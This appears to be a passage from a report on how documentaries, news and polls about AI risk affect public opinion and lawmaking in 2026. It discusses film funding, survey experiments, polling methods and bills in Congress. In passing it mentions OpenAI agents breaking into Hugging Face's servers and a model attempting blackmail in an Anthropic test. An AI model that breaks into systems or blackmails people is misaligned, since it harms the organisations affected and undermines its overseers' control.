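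Producer Diane Becker and her colleagues on *The AI Doc* first hoped to finish the film in nine months to a year. Becker says it was out of date "literally the minute we started making it". They decided to focus on what would still be true in six months or six years, such as how developers build AI and why companies race one another. This was a good decision, but some events still came too late to include. Around the January premiere, TheWrap pointed out that the film didn't cover Musk's chatbot Grok producing sexual images of real people without their consent.

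Interviews also become dated. Altman tells Roher that he is expecting a child in March, and TechRepublic notes that he became a parent in 2025. The interview therefore took place more than a year before the film opened in cinemas and at least 18 months before it reached Netflix. Showing the interview date on screen would let viewers see how old the footage is.

Muldowney and Bender mock a reviewer who called *Ghost in the Machine* behind the times. They argue that history doesn't go out of date when companies change their marketing. They are right about the history, but the film's view of what AI can do will become outdated, as anyone's would.

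Streaming gives filmmakers another chance to update a documentary, because the distributor can replace the file. In October 2026 Roher, a director of *The AI Doc* (2026), told Democracy Now! that he was "really scared" after AI-driven hacks and other incidents since the film's release. The filmmakers could add a dated note at the end of the streaming version that covers the main events since filming and corrects any errors.

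### Who made the films and who distributed them

| Film | Production | Distribution |
|---|---|---|
| *Do You Trust This Computer?* (2018) | Papercut Films | Musk sponsored a weekend of free streaming on Vimeo |
| *Deepfaking Sam Altman* (2025) | Hartbeat, All Facts and Vox Media Studios | Abramorama |
| *The AI Doc* (2026) | Playgrounds, Cottage M and Fishbowl Films | Focus Features in the United States, Universal abroad |
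| *Ghost in the Machine* (2026) | Valerie Veatch | ITVS, a nonprofit that supplies American public television |

A production company doesn't necessarily pay for the whole film, so this table can't show every investor. A reviewer who wants to know who paid should ask the producers for a full list of backers, and the producers should put that list in the credits.

The oldest film has the most obvious conflict of interest. In Chris Paine's *Do You Trust This Computer?*, Musk warns in an interview that a superintelligent AI could become an "immortal dictator". He then paid for people to watch the film for free. He had helped found OpenAI, and his car company was developing self-driving software, so he had commercial interests in how the public saw AI. His warning may have been sincere, but viewers needed to know that he was paying for the showing.

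Vox Media has a licensing deal with OpenAI, and its studio helped make *Deepfaking Sam Altman*, which mocks OpenAI's chief executive. The deal evidently didn't prevent the film, but it belongs in the credits.

### How many people watched

*The AI Doc* opened in 786 American cinemas on 27 March 2026. According to The Numbers' *The AI Doc* (2026), the film took $646,020 in its first weekend and $1,271,825 in two weeks. If tickets averaged $12, about 106,000 people saw it in that time, and the average cinema sold fewer than 70 tickets over the opening weekend. Takings fell by 61% the following weekend, and the film was available to watch at home by 14 April.

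The documentary later streamed on Peacock and reached Netflix in September. The Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Doc is Now on Netflix + All Major Streaming Platforms* (2026) tells supporters that "hundreds of millions of people" can now see it. That is roughly how many people have access to the services, not how many watched. For comparison, Netflix (2026) reported 9.7 million views for its most popular English-language film in the week of 14 September. Netflix publishes viewing hours for thousands of titles twice a year, so its figures for the second half of 2026 should give a better idea of the documentary's audience.

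Online videos can reach more people for far less money. In July 2025 the careers charity 80,000 Hours published a half-hour YouTube film about *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo helped write. The film drew several million views within months. Its makers had an interest to disclose, because the charity's largest funder was the foundation now called Coefficient Giving, which is also Tarbell's main donor.

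A view is a much weaker measure than a cinema ticket, because many viewers leave early. Total viewing time allows a fairer comparison. *The AI Doc* runs for 104 minutes, so 106,000 cinema visits come to about 184,000 hours. A YouTube video with a million views would match that if views averaged 11 minutes. Creators can see their average viewing time, so a reporter comparing audiences should ask for it.

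Small audiences can also matter if the right people are in them. *The AI Doc* partly grew out of a recorded talk, *The AI Dilemma*, by Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin of the Center for Humane Technology. Kwan sent the recording to Tremper, who later produced the film.

Online video creators can respond to an event within days, which is a clear advantage over cinema. However, videos are harder to correct than articles, because YouTube lets creators cut out a passage but not replace the file at the same address. A creator who has made a serious mistake should cut the passage, pin a comment explaining why, and mention the correction in the next video.

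### Impact campaigns and what to ask of viewers

An impact campaign uses screenings, partnerships and calls to action to get people to act after watching a film. Its organisers first decide who could act on the subject, such as teachers or legislators, then find groups that can reach those people and give them something to discuss or do.

A campaign can be purely educational. Dartmouth's *AI's Future Depends on Today's Choices* (2026) describes a well-attended screening of *The AI Doc*, followed by a discussion. The university's institute for computational science hosted the event with its arts centre. UCLA Law's listing for *Ghost in the Machine* advertised a three-hour event, with a panel after the 110-minute film. One panellist, Tiera Tanksley, also appears in the film. Adding a panellist who disputes the film's thesis would have given the audience more to discuss.

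The campaign around *The AI Doc* asks viewers to act. The film ends with suggestions for viewers, including what Reality TV World counts as five direct forms of action, and a QR code that leads to a website. The Center for Humane Technology's *“The AI Doc” Opens Friday* offers a discussion guide and asks viewers to join "The Human Movement", which wants to change the direction of AI. The centre's *The AI Doc*, which shares the film's title, offers a "roadmap" of seven principles, with specific laws and design standards. By September the centre was asking supporters to share the film with five people, host a screening and help create "massive public pressure".

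A discussion guide with open questions is educational, but a campaign that asks people to join a movement or support particular laws is advocacy. Filmmakers have every right to advocate, but they should say that they are doing so. The producers describe their film as nonpartisan, which is fair as far as Republicans and Democrats are concerned. It isn't neutral about AI, because Kwan wants viewers to leave certain that "the default path we're on is not the one we want".

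Harris's involvement needs the clearest disclosure. He and Raskin encouraged the producers to take up the subject, he appears in the film as a guide between the two camps, and the organisation he co-founded now recruits its viewers. He told the Associated Press that he has no financial stake in the film's success, but his organisation can gain members and influence from it. Weiss-Blatt also reports that the Future of Life Institute gave the organisation $500,000 for policy work and for coordinating messages about existential risk.

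Filmmakers can keep a campaign from shaping the film by finishing the edit before campaign partners see it, and by publishing what each partner pays. Before adding a call to action, they can ask whether people in the film who hold the opposing view would endorse it. Diamandis could probably recommend a discussion guide with open questions, but he might well refuse to join a movement against the path he thinks will transform human life for the better. If the filmmakers still want viewers to join, they can name the organisation on screen and state its connection to the film.

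## What coverage does to public attitudes

The producers of *The AI Doc* want viewers to leave the cinema convinced that AI is on the wrong path. It is hard to tell whether a film or news story has that effect. In a survey experiment, researchers show different material to randomly chosen groups and compare their answers. This lets them identify what caused a difference, but they usually measure it only within minutes of people seeing the material. Polls can track a whole country for years, but researchers can't use them to separate the effect of news coverage from that of everything else that happened.

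### Whether extinction headlines distract from immediate harms

Some critics, including the editors of *Nature*, fear that talk of extinction makes people care less about the harm AI already does. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this "distraction hypothesis" in three online experiments with 10,800 people. Hoes and Gilardi recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June.

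In each experiment, one group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about AI's immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that only the content would differ. Depending on the experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

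The table shows how far the extinction headlines moved these ratings.

| What people rated | Scale | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28* | | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 10 | | | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18* | | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 10 | | | +0.14 |
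| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

An asterisk marks a result that stayed statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 predictions in advance. By the usual 5% standard, three or four would appear to succeed by luck even if the headlines had no effect (69 × 0.05 = 3.45).

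The effects are small. A rise of 0.28 on a five-point scale is equivalent to 28 people in 100 moving up one step and the rest not moving. Participants still thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harm than existential harm, whichever headlines they had read.

The drop of 0.42 in May is what the critics would predict, and it narrowly missed significance after the correction. But the larger June experiment found no drop, and its published figures are consistent with anything from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4. The paper's title therefore slightly overstates its results, which are better evidence against a large distraction effect from five headlines than against a small one.

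The experiments also can't show whether the effect lasts until the next morning, or what happens when someone reads such headlines every week for a year. They don't test whether stories about extinction distract the public by displacing other coverage. If an editor drops an investigation into a flawed benefits system to make room for a story about extinction, readers never learn about the flaws, even though their concern about immediate harms in general might stay the same. Detecting this would require studying what newsrooms publish and what they cut.

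### Which warnings make people want to act

People can worry about a danger without acting on it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) looked for the warnings most likely to make people sign a petition or contact a politician. Two of its authors work for the Seismic Foundation, and the paper openly aims to mobilise the public to demand rules on AI. Its results may still be right, but campaigners choose messages that persuade, while a journalist also has to ask whether a message is in proportion to the danger.

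The team tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, in a survey of 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. Each person answered 15 questions, each of which showed four randomly chosen messages and asked which was most compelling and which was least. A typical respondent therefore saw each message about three times. With this method people have to choose between messages, whereas on an ordinary rating scale they can rate everything as important.

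Messages about jobs did best overall. Those about children also did well, and their scores varied least from one message to another. Messages about weapons of mass destruction ranked in the middle, those about inequality and mental health did poorly, and those about extinction came last. Extinction was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, though it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

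Each theme had only three messages, so one badly chosen message can change a theme's score. Mental health did poorly largely because of a single message about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real. Different messages about extinction might also have scored better. The method gives only relative scores, so a message that ranks last may still have an effect.

Even the winning theme might not lead to political action. People in focus groups worried a great deal about their jobs, but they rarely connected that worry with politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

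Trippenbach and colleagues wrote that appeals about distant or diffuse threats struggle to capture attention. Ten months later, Jacob Coxon's warning about extinction drew more than 150 million views in about two days, which is evidence against that claim. It is weaker evidence against their finding about mobilisation, because looking at a post is much easier than contacting a politician. Trippenbach and colleagues also argued that people respond to dangers they can easily picture. By September 2026 OpenAI's agents had already broken into another company's servers, so loss of control was easier to picture than it had been the previous autumn. Testing the same 18 messages again would show whether extinction now ranks higher.

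Shortly before that summer's incidents, very few Americans who expected AI to cause human extinction treated AI as a political priority. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken between 29 May and 3 June. In the poll, 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. Since 25% of all voters expected extinction but did not name AI as a top issue, only about 2% did both. That is about 7% of those who expected extinction (2 ÷ 27), close to the 6% among all voters.

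### What an hour of argument did at Harvard

A talk gives people much more of an argument than a headline does. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presented the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote, to about 180 people at Harvard. He spoke for 13 minutes, then spent about 35 answering objections from Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, before the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Kestin and Soares, compares the survey answers 89 people gave before and after the event.

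The median estimate of the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%, but the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and most people didn't change their answer. The survey offered seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the study used the midpoint of each, so a few people choosing higher ranges were enough to move the median from one midpoint to the next.

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Estimate rose | Unchanged | Estimate fell |
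|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% |
| All, including one person new to the subject | 89 | 33% | 61% | 7% |

Attitudes shifted most among newcomers, which matters for journalists because much of a general audience has never heard the arguments. The fall among self-described experts comes from just two people and could easily be chance.

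The audience was self-selected, the study had no comparison group, and some people may have given higher answers because they had just heard a speaker argue for them. Nobody asked the audience again a month later, so it is unclear whether the shift lasted.

### How far and how long films move viewers

An older film gives some idea of what a documentary or drama about AI could achieve. On 20 November 1983, the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a drama about a nuclear attack on Kansas, to roughly 100 million people. William Adams and colleagues polled Americans just before and after the broadcast, and reported in *Before and After The Day After* (1986) that opinions on nuclear policy had changed little.

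*An Inconvenient Truth*, Al Gore's 2006 documentary about climate change, had clearer effects, but they faded. The psychologist Jessica Nolan found in 2010 that viewers knew more about global warming afterwards, worried about it more and were more willing to cut their emissions, but this willingness did not necessarily lead to action over the next month. In *The Al Gore Effect* (2011), the economist Grant Jacobsen studied purchases of carbon offsets, which pay for projects meant to cancel out the buyer's emissions. In the two months after the film's release, purchases rose by about 50% in areas within ten miles of a cinema showing it, relative to other areas. Jacobsen found little evidence that people who bought offsets because of the film did so again a year later.

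Trippenbach and colleagues say both films succeeded in making an issue more salient, but they don't say by how much or for how long. This can be true even if the films barely changed opinions on missile policy, because they could still have made people think about nuclear war more often. They also point out that in 1983 millions of people still remembered bombed cities from the Second World War. Nobody has a comparable memory of an AI catastrophe, so a film about one might have less effect.

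The size of the audience limits what a film can do to national opinion. The roughly 106,000 people who saw *The AI Doc* in American cinemas in its first two weeks make up about 0.04% of the country's adults. Even if all of them had changed their minds, no national poll could have detected it. A film like this could affect national opinion only through later streaming, or through people who hear about it without seeing it.

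### What Americans told pollsters in September 2026

Four organisations published polls about AI in the month after Coxon resigned. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a poll for Politico, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports one by CBS itself. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) describe a poll by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. The fourth is Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

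| Poll | Date in September | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Politico | 13–15 (fieldwork) | 63% saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity |
| CBS News | 18 (publication) | Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 (fieldwork) | 64% said AI was developing too fast |
| Quinnipiac | 30 (publication) | 73% were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival |

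The polls found that most Americans were worried, but the percentages aren't interchangeable. Someone who thinks extinction is possible but unlikely could tell Quinnipiac that they are "somewhat concerned" and still tell Politico that the risk is low. A journalist who wrote that fear of extinction had risen from 63% to 73% in two weeks would be comparing answers to two different questions.

Poll results also depend on the answers people can choose from. When Politico's poll asked people to choose between pausing AI development and continuing it, 48% chose a pause. Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News also found that Americans wanted to slow AI rather than stop it. Some of Politico's 48% would probably have chosen a slowdown if the poll had offered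 one.

People worried about other dangers at least as much. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Quinnipiac found that 52% were more concerned about people using AI to do harm, and 33% about AI agents acting on their own.

About half of respondents to the Politico poll thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction mean it, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. A sizeable minority of the public therefore sided with the critics who called the September coverage an advertisement for AI.

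### How large a change has to be

A poll questions a sample of people, so two polls can differ even if nobody has changed their mind. For simple random samples, the change that chance alone could produce, 95 times in 100, is roughly:

margin for a change = 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

Here *p* is the share of people in each poll who gave a particular answer, and *n* is the number of people in each poll. If two polls of 1,000 people each have results near 50%, each result has a margin of error of 3.1 points and the change between them has a margin of 4.4 points, so a rise from 50% to 54% could be chance. Pollsters also weight their samples to match the population, which usually makes the true margin somewhat wider.

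The margin of error is wider for a subgroup than for the whole sample. If two polls of 1,000 people each include 300 liberals, a change among liberals has to exceed about 8 points to fall outside that margin. Newspapers often ignore this when they report that opinion has shifted among young people or in one region.

The formula accounts only for sampling error, not for differences between questions, which affect three polls about the pace of AI. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives a figure of 63% for February. YouGov (2026) found that 71% thought AI was moving too fast in May, and AP-NORC's figure in late September was 64%. These results aren't good evidence of a trend. Worry seems to have peaked in May, but Pew recorded 16% as "not sure", while almost everyone in the other two polls picked a speed. Without the unsure group,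 Pew's figure would be 75% (63 ÷ 84), and worry would seem to have fallen from February to September.

Even the same pollster's results can shift when the wording changes. About three weeks after the May poll, YouGov (2026) asked a similar but not identical question, and 59% of independents said AI was advancing too fast, down from 69%.

### Polls that repeat the same question

Long-run, comparable data on attitudes to AI are rare, according to Our World in Data, a research publication. The most useful series on extinction comes from YouGov, which has asked Americans how concerned they are that AI will "cause the end of the human race on Earth".

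On 3 April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that AI could cause human extinction. 46% were very or somewhat concerned, compared with 43% when YouGov asked again on 20 November. Between the two surveys, hundreds of researchers and executives signed the statement on extinction, and governments met at Bletchley Park. The coverage of these events evidently did not produce a lasting rise in concern about extinction. YouGov also ran a version in 2023 that changed the earlier questions, in case they had prompted people to worry, and got nearly the same result.

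By September 2026, concern about AI ending humanity had split along political lines. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 61% of liberals were concerned, up from 42% in 2023, while the share of conservatives was essentially unchanged, going from 45% to 44%. The rise among liberals is far too large to be chance.

Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), based on interviews with 1,397 adults between 19 and 23 March, found that 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44% in April 2025. When Quinnipiac repeated the question in the poll published on 30 September, the figure was 53%. Most of the change had therefore happened months before Coxon resigned. The September coverage may have changed how much people feared extinction, but it seems to have had little effect on how they expected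 AI to change their own lives.

Gallup (2026) found a similar rise before September. The share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good went from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026, but it had been 40% in 2023. A reporter who started the chart in 2025 would describe growing alarm, even though the share was almost the same as it had been three years earlier. Gallup's figures are lower than Quinnipiac's partly because Gallup lets people answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, which 52% chose.

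Tracking public worry about AI and jobs takes more than one poll series. YouGov found that the share of American workers worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI stayed at 34% or 35% from July 2023 into 2025. But Quinnipiac University (2026) found that the share of all adults who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. Both findings can be right, since people can expect a worse job market without expecting to lose their own job.

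### Why a rise after coverage isn't proof

Suppose YouGov had found that concern among liberals jumped the week after Coxon's post. Coverage would be one plausible cause among several. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's servers in July, and many towns were arguing over data centres. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that the share of people who had tried at least one major AI tool rose from 50% in November 2024 to 72% in the summer of 2026, and some of them may have formed an opinion from their own experience.

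YouGov's actual comparison spans three years, so it is much weaker evidence about the September coverage. Anyone who attributes the change to that coverage also has to explain why liberals' views shifted and conservatives' did not, though both groups could see the news about Coxon. They may have followed different outlets or taken their lead from politicians. President Trump has opposed slowing AI down, which could have reassured some conservatives and alarmed some liberals.

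The timing fits a political explanation fairly well. Rutgers University found that between late 2024 and August 2026, the share of Democrats confident that AI would act in the public interest fell from 56% to 44%, while the share of Republicans rose from 45% to 56%. Overall confidence hardly changed. The parties had swapped places before the September warnings. But Travis M. of the website Clearer Thinking found that political alignment had no significant effect on overall concern about AI in data from October 2025. The studies measured different things, so they don't show exactly when the split emerged.

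Public worry can also increase coverage, because editors publish more about AI when they think readers are worried. Pollsters are more likely to ask about extinction when it is already in the news. Most of the September polls have no matching poll from August, so they show how people felt after the coverage but not whether their feelings had changed.

A researcher could test the effect of coverage by offering to pay a random half of a large group to watch a documentary about AI, then surveying everyone a month later. Say 60% of those offered payment watch it, and 10% of the others watch it anyway. If 55% of those offered payment are concerned about AI, compared with 50% of the others, the offer raised viewing by 50 points and concern by 5. The film would therefore have raised concern by 10 points among the people who watched because of the offer (5 ÷ 0.50), provided that the offer itself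 didn't affect anyone's opinion. This takes longer and costs more than an ordinary poll, but an ordinary poll can't isolate the film's effect.

### Concern and knowledge

A documentary can leave viewers more worried about AI without helping them understand it any better. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks, but he also brought up *Terminator*, the 1984 film in which robots try to wipe out humanity. A poll would count Theusch's concern the same way whether it came from careful reporting or from *Terminator*.

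Most surveys measure only how much people think they know about AI. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 50% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. Like the similar pattern among AI experts, this doesn't show that knowledge causes worry, and some of those who claim to know a great deal may overestimate their knowledge.

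Between 5 July and 1 August 2026, Rutgers University researchers tested 5,154 adults' knowledge of AI by asking them to judge whether 12 statements were accurate. The average score was 48%, about what people would get by tossing a coin for every answer. Yet 59% said they understood the basics of how AI works, up from 50% in late 2024. Among daily AI users, 82% said they understood the basics, but their average score was 49%. The sample came from an online panel, so the exact figures may not hold for the whole country, but that can't explain such a wide gap between how many people said they understood AI and how well they scored.

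Confidence can also grow after a persuasive talk. At the Harvard event, people who had known little about the subject became 0.8 points more confident in their estimates, on a five-point scale, after about an hour. The survey didn't test whether they could explain the arguments or the objections to them.

The Rutgers survey ended five weeks before Coxon resigned, so it can't show whether people learned anything from the September coverage. An outlet could test its own stories at little cost by sending an AI explainer to a random half of a few hundred volunteers, then giving everyone the same short quiz a week later. After a story on Anthropic's blackmail test, for example, one question could be whether the person the model tried to blackmail was real.

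## What coverage does to law and policy

News coverage of AI may not lead to a law, because a bill still needs a majority in the legislature. Jacob Coxon's warning spread widely in September 2026, but eight weeks later Congress had not passed any of the AI safety bills its members were promoting. Research on other subjects shows that coverage can start a national discussion, and in at least one case a film probably helped change local laws. Most of the evidence on AI concerns the timing of coverage and political action.

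### From a report to a law

| Step | What has to happen | How it commonly fails |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | People notice the report | Other news replaces it within days |
| Salience | They rank the issue above others | Worried voters still care more about other issues |
| Incentive | Politicians expect to gain by acting | Party leaders, donors or the president want something else |
| Proposal | Someone has a text that lawmakers can vote on | Its supporters disagree about what it should require |
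| Vote | Leaders schedule it and enough members agree | Time runs out, or an opponent blocks it |

If each of the five steps had an even chance of succeeding once the previous one had, about 3% of heavily covered issues would lead to a law (0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03). Nobody knows the real chances, but even once a bill is introduced, it usually fails. American state legislators introduced 191 AI bills in 2023, and 14 of them, or about 7%, became law that year (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025, *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*).

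The steps don't always happen in this order. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft bill by a Democrat and a Republican that was ready three months before Coxon resigned. A lobbyist can also take a proposal straight to a politician, without any public attention.

### An experiment with real news outlets

In *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*, King, Schneer and White (2017) randomized when stories ran, because public interest can also drive coverage.

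The researchers spent nearly five years persuading American outlets, most of them small, to cooperate, and 33 took part in the main experiment. For each test, the researchers chose one of 11 policy areas, such as immigration, jobs or climate, and two to five outlets agreed on a subject within it and prepared articles. The researchers then picked two consecutive weeks in which they expected similar news and randomly chose one for publication. The outlets carried on as usual in the other week. The team ran 35 of these tests between October 2014 and March 2016.

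On the first day, the articles raised the number of Twitter posts about the whole policy area by 19.4%, but the increase had disappeared by the sixth day. Over the week, the articles led to 13,166 extra posts, an increase of 10.4% compared with a whole week's posts. The extra posts also equalled 62.7% of an average day's posts, which a reporter could easily misstate as "news coverage raises discussion by 63%". Opinion in the posts shifted by 2.3 percentage points towards the view the articles took. The effects were similar for Democrats and Republicans.

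This is strong evidence that even a few small outlets can get more people talking about an issue. It covers only the first step towards a law, because King and colleagues counted posts and did not follow any bills. AI wasn't one of the 11 areas. The researchers also chose quiet weeks and avoided breaking news, so a huge story could have a much larger effect. Discussion of water issues jumped by more than 300% for a day after a surprise *New York Times* story about fracking and drinking water, they found, though nobody had randomised that story.

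### *GasLand* and local fracking bans

Fracking extracts gas by pumping water, sand and chemicals into rock at high pressure. Josh Fox's documentary *GasLand*, which HBO broadcast in June 2010, showed people who lived near gas wells setting fire to their tap water. In *No Fracking Way!* (2015), Vasi, Walker and colleagues studied whether local screenings of the film led to fracking bans. They followed 3,322 cities in New York, Ohio, Pennsylvania and West Virginia for 1,038 days, recording screenings within five miles, anti-fracking events and bans.

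In the two months after a screening, nearby cities held anti-fracking events at a rate about 45% higher than the researchers' model would otherwise predict (e^0.375 ≈ 1.45). Over four months, the rate was about 19% higher (e^0.171 ≈ 1.19). The model accounted for population, income, politics and distance from gas wells, among other things. Cities with more of these events were also more likely to ban fracking.

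Screenings predicted bans too, but this link was no longer statistically significant once the researchers included protests in the model. Vasi and colleagues concluded that the film had influenced bans indirectly, by encouraging local protest. The evidence for this is weaker than the loss of significance suggests, because including protests reduced the coefficient for screenings by only about a fifth, from 0.634 to 0.511. The protests they counted therefore explain only a small part of the link between screenings and bans.

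Local activists organised some of the *GasLand* screenings and council members organised others, so towns already turning against fracking were probably more likely to show the film. The researchers also compared similar cities with and without screenings, and still found more protest in the cities with screenings over the following two months. That makes it more likely that the screenings had an effect, but matching can't remove unmeasured differences between the cities. *GasLand* was also nominated for an Oscar, and most documentaries get far less attention.

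The researchers did not test whether the film was accurate. According to Hart Energy, the oil and gas industry called it misleading. A film can help change the law even if it is wrong, so a director who hopes for that result has more reason to check the facts.

Campaigners against fracking could also win locally, because a town council could ban it, and a city was more likely to do so if others nearby already had. A town council can't stop OpenAI from training a model, but it can refuse permission for a data centre. If AI has an equivalent of the fracking bans, it is probably these decisions. Lichtenberg cites a Data Center Watch count of at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed in the first quarter of 2026.

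### The 2023 letters and the Bletchley summit

In late March 2023 the British government published a white paper that favoured light regulation and gave little space to extinction. Its priorities changed within about ten weeks. On 7 June the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced the Bletchley summit, which took place that November. Two public warnings had come before his announcement, the March letter asking for a pause and the extinction statement of 30 May.

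Coverage of the warnings is one possible reason the British government built its AI summit around catastrophic risk, and private meetings are another. On 24 May Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who all signed the extinction statement published six days later. He could therefore have heard the warning directly from them rather than through the press. The government had also announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI in April, and it wanted Britain to lead internationally on the subject. The letters and their coverage probably made it easier to focus the summit on catastrophic risk, but nobody has shown that they were necessary.

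The warnings did not bring about the pause requested in the March letter. The declaration that 28 countries and the European Union signed at Bletchley created no binding duties for developers. The warnings seem to have influenced what governments discussed more than what companies had to do.

Local elected officials in the US also became more supportive of regulating AI around this time. Hatz and colleagues surveyed about 500 of them in spring 2022 and a similar number in May and June 2023. The share who wanted the government to regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%, and among Republicans from 43% to 68%. With samples of this size, chance alone would rarely change the overall share by more than about 6 points. But OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys, so some of the rise may have come from officials trying it themselves rather than from coverage. The researchers say they can't rule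 out other influences. These officials also risked little by supporting regulation, since 57% thought they were unlikely to have to make decisions about AI in the next few years.

In Congress, members proposed 181 AI bills in 2023, up from 88 the year before, but did not pass a comprehensive law.

### What politicians did after the September warnings

Within about two days of Coxon's post, Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, called the risk "scary as hell", according to Lichtenberg. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator, promised a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence and a Labour MP proposed banning development of "out-of-control" models, though neither was announcing government policy.

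Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action. Their leaders showed much less urgency. The House had only four working days left before the election, and Speaker Mike Johnson planned to use some of that time on a narrow bill about data centres. Many Democrats talked about acting in 2027 if they won. One senior Democrat said anonymously of Coxon, "I think he's wrong."

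The table shows how far the main proposals had got by early October. Its sources are Solender's article and five others: Solender (2026), *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*; Cappelletti (2026), *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*; Everett and Gold (2026), *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*; Raw Story (2026), *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor*; and Roll Call (2026), *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*.

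| Proposal | Supporters | Last reported position |
|---|---|---|
| Ban superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI until federal rules exist | Sanders and Greg Casar, a House Democrat | Unveiled on 23 September, with little chance of passing |
| Make developers take reasonable steps to prevent catastrophe | Senators from both parties | Talks at a standstill on 29 September |
| Require an off switch that a person controls | Ted Lieu (Democrat) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican) | Already a bill; Lieu was promoting it |
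| Hawley–Blumenthal AI bill | Josh Hawley (Republican) and Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) | Sponsors asked for a vote in mid-September |
| Let people sue over AI deepfakes | Marsha Blackburn (Republican) | Cruz blocked it on 30 September |
| Federal testing of frontier AI | Maria Cantwell (Democrat) | Principles published on 7 October, not a bill |

Congress therefore had attention and plenty of proposals, but party leaders had little incentive to hurry, and President Trump opposed regulation. The senators also couldn't agree on a text. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) describes their talks as the most likely route to a law that year, but they were already arguing about how far to go in the week Coxon resigned. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the negotiators also wanted to override state AI laws.

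By the end of the month, Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, the Democrat he was working with, agreed that their committee would not act before the election. Cruz said any markup, a session in which a committee amends a bill and votes on it, would have to wait for the "lame duck" weeks between the election and the new Congress. "I'm frustrated by that," he added. Cruz chairs the committee, but his alarm and frustration were evidently not enough to produce an agreement.

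Some states had already acted. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes a July 2026 Illinois law that will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers starting in 2028. The law came before Coxon's warning, so the September coverage cannot have caused it.

### Anthropic's leaked bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the draft would have let the government block a model only by showing a court that there was an imminent catastrophic risk. Model evaluators would not have needed a licence, and the bill would have overridden some state laws.

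Safety advocates said the draft was weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic then said the draft's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. The company's explanation may be true, since early drafts often contain careless wording, but it promised the rewrite only after outsiders had read the text.

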